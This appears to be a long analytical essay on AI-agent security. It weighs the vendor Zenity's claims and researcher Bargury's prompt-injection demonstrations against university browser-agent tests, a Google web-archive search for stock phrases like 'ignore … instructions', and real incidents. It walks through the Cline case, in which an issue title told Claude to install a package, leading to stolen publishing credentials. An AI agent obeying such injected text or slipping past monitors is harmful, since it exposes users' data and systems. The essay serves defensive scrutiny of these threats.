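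Zenity sells the hard boundaries Bargury described, but only for some of the rules its customers write. Zenity's *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI* gives some examples from customers. An asset manager stops all its agents from contacting certain outside websites. This is a hard boundary in Bargury's sense, because ordinary software can compare an address with a list, and no clever wording will change the result. A financial firm's rule that every agent must have a registered human owner is also a hard boundary. The firm also blocks any message that names a confidential project, but this rule is easier to get round, because a message can refer to the project without naming it.

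Other rules apply to several steps together. Zenity says it can stop an agent that handled sensitive data three steps ago and is now sending something out. Bargury had explained in his essay why this is difficult. Programmers can trace user input through normal software and see whether it reaches the database, but nobody can do this inside a language model. So when an agent reads a file and then searches the web, an observer can't tell whether anything from the file went into the search.

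Zenity can avoid judging individual messages by blocking every outgoing message once an agent has accessed sensitive data. That would be a firm limit, but a customer service agent could no longer do its job, because it has to read a customer's file and then write to the customer. If the software instead judges which messages are suspicious, the agent stays useful but the boundary becomes soft again. Zenity's monitoring for drift from an agent's purpose relies on this kind of judgement, which can be wrong.

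Zenity's marketing omits this choice. In *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, a guide on the company's website, Wise writes that strict enforcement and a useful agent "aren't in tension" if the customer introduces rules properly. Wise recommends first running each rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This is sensible advice and will prevent some outages. But if the trial shows that a rule would block legitimate work, the customer still has to loosen the rule or accept a less capable agent, which is the tradeoff Bargury described.

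In April 2026 Zenity (2026) was also promoting "intent-aware detection" and saying that "Static, policy-based controls have proven insufficient." A list of forbidden websites is a static, policy-based control, and it is among the hardest boundaries Zenity offers. A good product can combine such controls with detection. Bargury's position has been fairly consistent, but the company has turned his term into a slogan for the whole package, including some things he would call soft.

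AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter by someone who sold security tools for almost ten years, warns that whether a threat is real and whether a product fixes it are separate claims. Bargury's demonstrations are evidence only that the threat is real. The newsletter suggests that buyers ask a vendor what its product doesn't cover, and whether its boundary is deterministic or "another model checking the first one".

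### Will better models make the products unnecessary?

Schulhoff thinks vendors can't solve prompt injection. An investor might worry instead that OpenAI and its rivals will solve enough of it to leave the vendors with little to sell. The easiest part to solve should be the crude attack, in which a model obeys an order hidden in a web page it can identify as untrusted. A company that sells filters for such orders could lose most of its value when a better model comes out.

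Some people at OpenAI have been hopeful about stopping prompt injection. Bargury attended an OpenAI security conference in May 2025 and wrote down the question session from memory on his site. By his account, one speaker said that research under way might stop prompt injection completely, and that people should not deploy agents that can do real harm in the meantime. OpenAI was publicly less optimistic by that December.

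Bargury has argued directly with OpenAI on this point. In November 2025 he responded to a long public statement by Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, on how it protected its Atlas browser. He praised Stuckey for engaging openly and agreed that prompt injection resembles malware, but rejected the plan to train models harder and block new attacks quickly: "Blocking yet another prompt is not a defense strategy it's a PR strategy." He recalled that OpenAI had once presented a way to end most prompt injections, by teaching models to prioritize instructions according to who gave them. He said it "had no impact on attackers", but gave no measurements to support this.

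He makes a better argument elsewhere in the same notes, which is that an attacker can change an agent's decision by changing the information it receives, without giving it any instructions. For example, an accounts agent might receive a forged but believable email saying that a supplier has changed banks. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to determine whether the email was genuine. This kind of fraud also works on people, and a better model may come no closer to eliminating it than a careful clerk does.

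Improvements in AI models threaten Zenity's business less than that of a company that only filters prompts, because Zenity also tracks agents and limits their actions. The threat to its publicity is greater, since many of Bargury's demonstrations begin with a hidden instruction and would be much less persuasive if models stopped following such instructions.

A second objection, which applies more directly to Zenity, is that a heavily restricted agent isn't worth having. Companies buy agents because they can use a lot of information and choose their own steps, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every situation. On this view, the products that survive will be those that judge an agent's intentions and results. Bargury accepts the point about restrictions, since he says himself that hard boundaries make agents less useful. Zenity's intent detection fits the description of the surviving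 products quite well, but it is the soft kind of protection he trusts less. Zenity can't fully solve this problem by adding features, because the limits it can guarantee are the ones that most reduce an agent's usefulness to the customer.

Posture management, Zenity's original business, assesses an agent without considering the data it will later read. This was a serious gap when Zenity only scanned settings. Help Net Security's *Zenity advances context-aware security for AI agents* reports that in March 2026 the company released a version that combines an agent's settings with its behaviour and signs of attack. The objection now applies mostly to customers who buy the scan and don't use the other features.

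### Fear, and who writes the headline

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, makes a broader complaint about the industry in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He disputes the claim that AI lets criminals move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He points out that malware was spreading by itself long before language models. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. He recommends older measures, such as limiting accounts to the privileges they need and separating parts of a network.

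Hutchins is writing about criminals who use AI, while Bargury studies attacks on AI agents, so most of this evidence doesn't apply to Bargury's work. Hutchins's account of marketing departments is relevant, though. He writes that he has lost count of the times somebody quoted a respected company's alarming conclusion about AI to him, and the researcher behind it then told him that marketing had changed the article and that they didn't agree with it.

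Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) makes a similar charge about products. It says vendors frighten customers and then offer an "antidote", often a promise to cover every item on the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS lists. Covering a list doesn't show that a particular company's agent is safe. This is a fair warning about Zenity, which helps to write both lists and cites that work as evidence of its leadership. Gray Swan is also a security vendor, and near the end of the article it recommends its own testing platform and attack software under the label "Antidote".

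Critics tend to treat three different faults as one. A finding can be false, it can be true but selective because the publisher left out results that pointed the other way, or it can be true and complete but have a headline that makes it sound worse than it is. A useful list of vendors' "sins" on ramimac.me, a security researcher's site, includes two that don't require a false result: presenting old techniques as new and failing to mention that a threat never caused harm.

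Hutchins's PromptLock example involves the claim that comes closest to being false. Vendors and technology sites spent weeks discussing PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with Hutchins's conclusions but objects that he is selective in accepting the security company CrowdStrike's figures on how fast intruders move while dismissing its figure on AI-enabled attackers, which came from the same press release. The objection is partly fair, though Hutchins also argues that his advice would hold even if CrowdStrike were right about AI.

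None of these critics says vendors fake attacks on AI agents, and Schulhoff's complaint depends on the attacks being real. The third fault is easiest to document for Zenity because Bargury published his own account of AgentFlayer two days after the company's press release. In mbgsec's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), he listed what each attack needed and what had happened to each report.

| Product | Bargury's label | Status he gave |
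| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Zero-click | Fixed, $1,111 reward |
| Copilot Studio | Zero-click | Fixed, $8,000 reward |
| Cursor with Jira | Zero-click | Closed; Cursor called it a known issue |
| Salesforce Einstein | Zero-click | Closed; Salesforce said it was working on a fix |
| Google Gemini | One-click | Closed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | One-click | Closed |

Bargury gave the press release's "zero-click" label to only four of the six attacks. He also explained that "fixed" meant only that the injection his team had used no longer worked. The release left out this qualification, which matters a great deal to customers. This looks like a mild case of what Hutchins describes, in which the researcher's version is more careful than the company's. Bargury's version can also be criticised, because he counts an attack as zero-click when the user has no practical way to protect themselves,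 and so includes the Cursor attack, which starts when a developer asks Cursor to look at a ticket.

Bargury also objects to hype from other companies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign. Bargury thought this was important, but wrote that the report "sells a 'super advanced threat'" without enough evidence, and that it lacked the technical details other companies would need to look for the same attackers. That month he also praised MITRE ATLAS for marking whether an attack technique had worked only in research, in a demonstration or in a real incident, which he called a "very important nuance".

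Bargury defends the showmanship on practical grounds. When Anthropic ruled one of Johann Rehberger's reports out of scope, he asked why "we need to keep showing big hacks on big stages" to get such things fixed. Public pressure may well be necessary with some platform makers. That gives a researcher a reason to make a demonstration dramatic, but it doesn't excuse a company from saying which threats are still only demonstrations. In the AgentFlayer release, Kliger said, without giving evidence, that attacks were already under way. That statement fails the test Bargury applied to Anthropic.

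## What the evidence shows about accuracy, danger and the remedy

The most useful check on Bargury's and Zenity's findings comes from researchers who don't sell protection for agents. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), both at the University of Washington, tested all five browsers that Bargury's team later attacked on stage, along with Brave and Firefox. Their results support much of Zenity's diagnosis, but not every attack it has reported.

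### The University of Washington tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests by hand in late January and early February 2026. They built small websites about a woman called Alice, whose pages named different animals she likes. They then asked an agent about Alice and could tell from its answer which pages it had read. Some test pages had a page from another website embedded in them, the way an advertisement is. The same-origin policy is supposed to stop either page from reading the other.

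They also tested whether each agent would type into a page at the user's request, and whether it would do so because of instructions on the page. In the second test, the user had told the agent to follow those instructions, which made an attacker's task easy.

| Browser agent | Read an embedded page from another site | Typed into a page for the user | Typed because the page said to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
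| ChatGPT Atlas, in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The researchers consider only the first four exposed to attacks across websites. They carried out a full data theft only on Atlas, where a page stole data from a page embedded in it, and an embedded page stole data from the page around it. University of Washington staff compared the second attack to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's emails.

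On Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers found everything an attacker would need except a prompt injection that worked. They tried only a simple one, which the agents refused. OpenAI declined the Atlas report because it lacked a complete prompt injection.

The study therefore confirms Zenity's account of what a hijacked browser agent could reach. Claude could read a password displayed as dots and run its own code inside any page. The study doesn't confirm that a hidden instruction in an ordinary email would hijack Claude, Gemini or Comet. The evidence for that comes mainly from Zenity, though Perplexity's repeated repairs to Comet support it. The rewards OpenAI and Microsoft paid for the earlier AgentFlayer attacks are also evidence that those attacks worked, since companies rarely pay for ones that don't.

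The Washington study's results for Edge don't match Zenity's. Copilot replied to Roesner and Kohlbrenner that it could not control elements on a website, but six months later Zenity reported using it to corrupt an entire database. Microsoft may have given Copilot new powers in between, as Google did with Gemini during the tests. Still, the Washington study does not support Zenity's claim about Edge.

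Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, and Microsoft's browser did well in it. But the researchers also reported a less flattering result, that Copilot was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different websites.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, cites other teams' reports of similar attacks on Atlas, Claude and coding agents from Google and GitHub. Several of these reports come from security vendors, which, like Zenity, have an interest in showing that agents are unsafe. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), by a second research team, presents a benchmark for the browser weakness. In it, a language model repeatedly rewrites the text planted on a page to find a version that makes the agent carry data from one website to another.

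Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. Their advice is stricter than that of Zenity, which wants companies to keep deploying agents and monitor them with its software. Commercial interest therefore doesn't always push a vendor towards the most alarming advice.

### Where the 80,000 figure came from

Zenity's best-known statistic is much weaker than its attack research. In its October 2024 funding announcement, Zenity reported 80,000 "AI agents, apps, and automations" per large enterprise, 62% of them flawed. It took these figures from a report it had published the month before on copilots and low-code software.

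The original press release, reprinted in CIO Influence's *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security*, described the same total as "apps and copilots". It also said the average large organisation had built just over 2,600 copilots, about 3% of the total. Copilots are the closest thing in the data to AI agents.

Zenity said the data came from "many of the world's largest organizations" in five industries, but did not say how many or how it chose them. They seem likely to have been its customers, since Zenity's business is scanning this software. If so, they probably had more low-code software than most organizations and more reason to worry about it.

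The definition of a flaw was broad too. In a webinar on the report, Zenity said the 62% was the share of apps and copilots with "at least one security violation". Zenity's *The State of Enterprise Copilots and Low-Code Development* lists the most common problems as misused permissions, login failures, and poor handling of data and passwords. These can be serious, but a form that too many employees can open is much less dangerous than an agent that a stranger can take over.

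The 62% figure is also odd. According to the press release, the 80,000 items had roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities in total, a ratio of 62.5%. If 62% of the items had at least one vulnerability, almost none could have had more than one. Zenity may have counted each flawed item once. Or somebody may have divided vulnerabilities by items and mistaken the result for the share of items with a flaw, in which case the real share would be lower.

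Later descriptions of the figure increasingly tied it to AI. In its report on the funding announcement, SiliconANGLE (2024) described 80,000 apps "with built-in AI copilots or AI-powered automation", which the original data doesn't support. By early 2025 Zenity's home page, *Secure AI Agents Everywhere*, displayed ">80,000" under a line about profiling "all AI Agents in use across the enterprise". The smaller print still mentioned apps and automations, but a hurried reader would have concluded that a typical large company had 80,000 agents.

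Zenity had a better number available. It found that 63% of the copilots were shared too widely, or about 1,600 per organisation. That figure is about AI and is worrying for 2024, but it is one-thirtieth of the number of flawed "AI agents, apps, and automations" implied by the funding announcement.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

A count of flaws doesn't show how often criminals exploit them. Kliger said that attackers were already exploiting AI agents, but five months later Bargury wrote in mbgsec's *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026) that there had been no publicly confirmed incident until that month. He also said that his team had seen attackers "poking around at AI systems" and that people shared stories in private forums. Kliger may have had such cases in mind, although "poking around" falls short of the exploitation he described.

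The confirmation Bargury announced came from GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers and records who attacks them, and it had little to do with prompt injection. Over eleven days, two internet addresses sent these decoys more than 80,000 requests, meant to find badly configured servers that would give free access to commercial AI models. The requests contained harmless questions, such as how many states there are in the United States, to reveal which model answered. GreyNoise judged that a professional criminal was preparing a target list. It described a second campaign in the same report as probably the work of security researchers.

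Bargury noticed that the attackers had also asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known test of language models, and concluded that they had the skill needed for prompt injection. The question had been widely shared on social media, so asking it is weak evidence of that skill.

His claim of a first is also doubtful. In July 2025 he had written about an attacker who used a stolen access token to put a malicious prompt into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, and noted that Amazon had confirmed it. Zenity's *GreyNoise Findings*, published on the company blog, nevertheless repeated the claim and said that AI systems were now "operational targets".

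A much better example came the following month. Cline, a popular AI coding assistant, was using Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports filed on its GitHub page. According to Willison (2026), the setup put the title of each report into Claude's instructions and allowed Claude to run commands, so anyone could give Claude orders by filing a report.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed what followed:

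1. In late January somebody filed a report whose title told Claude to install a certain package before continuing.
2. Installing the package ran the attacker's code, which planted files in a store that Cline's nightly build process reused.
3. The nightly build loaded those files and leaked the credentials Cline used to publish its software.
4. On 17 February the attacker used the stolen credentials to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent.

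Developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The attack used prompt injection against a real company, and the developers it reached had done nothing careless. The harm seems to have been slight, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline said the release delivered no malicious code. Bargury thought the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, although his company sells protection against this kind of attack and he could easily have described it as something worse.

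Both sides of the argument over publishing attacks can use the Cline case. A researcher named Adnan Khan had found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. By Bargury's account, Cline ignored the report and three further messages, then fixed the flaw about half an hour after Khan published it on 9 February, which suggests that public pressure prompted the fix. But the attacker had copied a working prompt from Khan's test project, which was publicly visible on GitHub.

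In April 2026 Google published a much larger search for prompt injections, using Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Google searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore … instructions", used Gemini to assess whether the text looked out of place, and then had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and requests that AI systems stay away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

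Google searched a web archive and found no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This is modest evidence against the fear that publication quickly helps large numbers of criminals. But searching for well-known phrases is more likely to catch clumsy attackers than careful ones, and the archive contains none of the private emails and calendar invitations that Zenity's demonstrations rely on.

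In the costliest incident, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes how they infected an engineer's computer through a bogus coding test, then used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. This incident is also the easiest to misread, because the hackers used an AI tool they found once they were inside the network, but nothing in Binance's account, as Constantin reports it, involves a prompt injection.

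Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious behaviour in video calls, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the rest of the attack was conventional: "None of it required a model." The theft is a good reason to limit what internal AI tools can access, but it does not prove that hidden instructions are costing companies billions.

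Among these cases, only Cline involved a prompt injection that compromised a company, and the attack did little lasting damage. Bargury answers that most companies wouldn't notice if someone hijacked their agents. He is probably right that many aren't looking, and victims often have reasons to keep quiet. But if a lack of reported attacks is treated as a sign of hidden ones, even a long period without reports could never be evidence against the danger. The public evidence is consistent with a real, easily exploited weakness that criminals had only begun to use.

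### Progress by the platform makers

Models have become harder to fool with simple tricks. Claude, Gemini and Comet refused the Washington researchers' instruction, even though the user had asked them to follow it. Yet weeks before those tests, in December and January, Zenity had told Anthropic that it had hijacked Claude. Presumably Zenity's prompts were better, as the revised prompts were in the adaptive-attack experiments.

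A low attack rate in a platform maker's own tests therefore needs careful reading. Willison has called a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" against an attacker who keeps looking for the 1% that get through.

Like OpenAI, Google doesn't expect a final fix. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

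Some platform makers also restrict what their agents can do, which helps even when an attack fools the model. Firefox's agent receives only the text of the page that the user asks it to summarise, with no sign of any embedded page. Anthropic blocks Claude from sensitive sites such as banks. Google tries to confine Gemini to websites related to the user's task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't tell how it decides which sites are related or whether an attacker could influence the decision. In their tests, Firefox's agent was the least risky and the least capable.

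Better resistance to injections wouldn't remove every risk. Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on earlier conversations when answering questions about new pages. The researchers suggest that an agent that had once summarised a fake bank's website might later give the user the fake bank's phone number. This could happen without any hidden instruction if the agent lost track of where it had read the number.

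Outsiders often have little evidence of how much a product has improved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety information that companies publish about their agents, rated Comet among the most autonomous products it covered but found no documented outside testing of it. The browser tests are also getting old. Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in August 2026, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), six months after the Washington researchers tested it. The results don't show how well today's models resist an attack, but the researchers' point about access still applies wherever an agent can read and act across websites.

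### Does Zenity's product stop these attacks?

F5 acknowledges that Zenity depends on what each agent's maker allows. Anand, F5's chief product officer, wrote that "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations", as Otto reports. If a browser's maker lets outside software read a log but not stop an action, Zenity may be able to alert a customer to a hijacking but not prevent it. So showing that five browsers are vulnerable doesn't show that Zenity can protect someone using any of them.

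Anand had a reason to mention this, since F5 plans to supply the missing part. F5's equipment sits between agents and the services they use, where it can block requests directly. In Anand's example, an agent reads a calendar invitation normally while F5 blocks the instruction hidden in it. To do that, the software must recognise the instruction, which guardrails repeatedly fail to do. Better information about the agent's task should help, but it won't make detection certain.

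Zenity offers customer results as evidence that its product works. In early 2025 its home page quoted one customer that had fixed 90% of its existing vulnerabilities in four months with two full-time staff, another that reported a 90% fall in security violations, and a third that had dealt with 80,000 vulnerabilities in three months. Most of those 80,000 were presumably settings that the customer could change in bulk, since there were too many to fix one at a time.

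These results suggest that the product is useful for tidying up permissions. But the measure of success is a count of problems, apparently the ones Zenity's own scanner found, and a customer can clear thousands of warnings without closing the route an attacker would take. None of these figures comes from a trial in which attackers tried to hijack a protected agent. Zenity also says its revenue tripled in each of the past two years, which shows that companies are worried and like what they are offered, but not that the product stops attacks.

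A convincing test would run the AgentFlayer and PleaseFix attacks against the same agents with and without Zenity's protection. The attackers would need to know how the product works and have time to adapt, and the testers would need to measure how much legitimate work it blocked. Zenity already has the attacks, and an outside laboratory could run the trial.

The Cline attack suggests that posture management, the least glamorous part of Zenity's product, may be the most useful. It is meant to find setups like Cline's, where a bot took text from strangers and could run commands. A routine review of permissions should have caught that combination without anyone having to detect a malicious prompt. But Zenity could have found it only if it had been connected to the place where the bot ran, and Cline fixed the problem by deleting the workflow.
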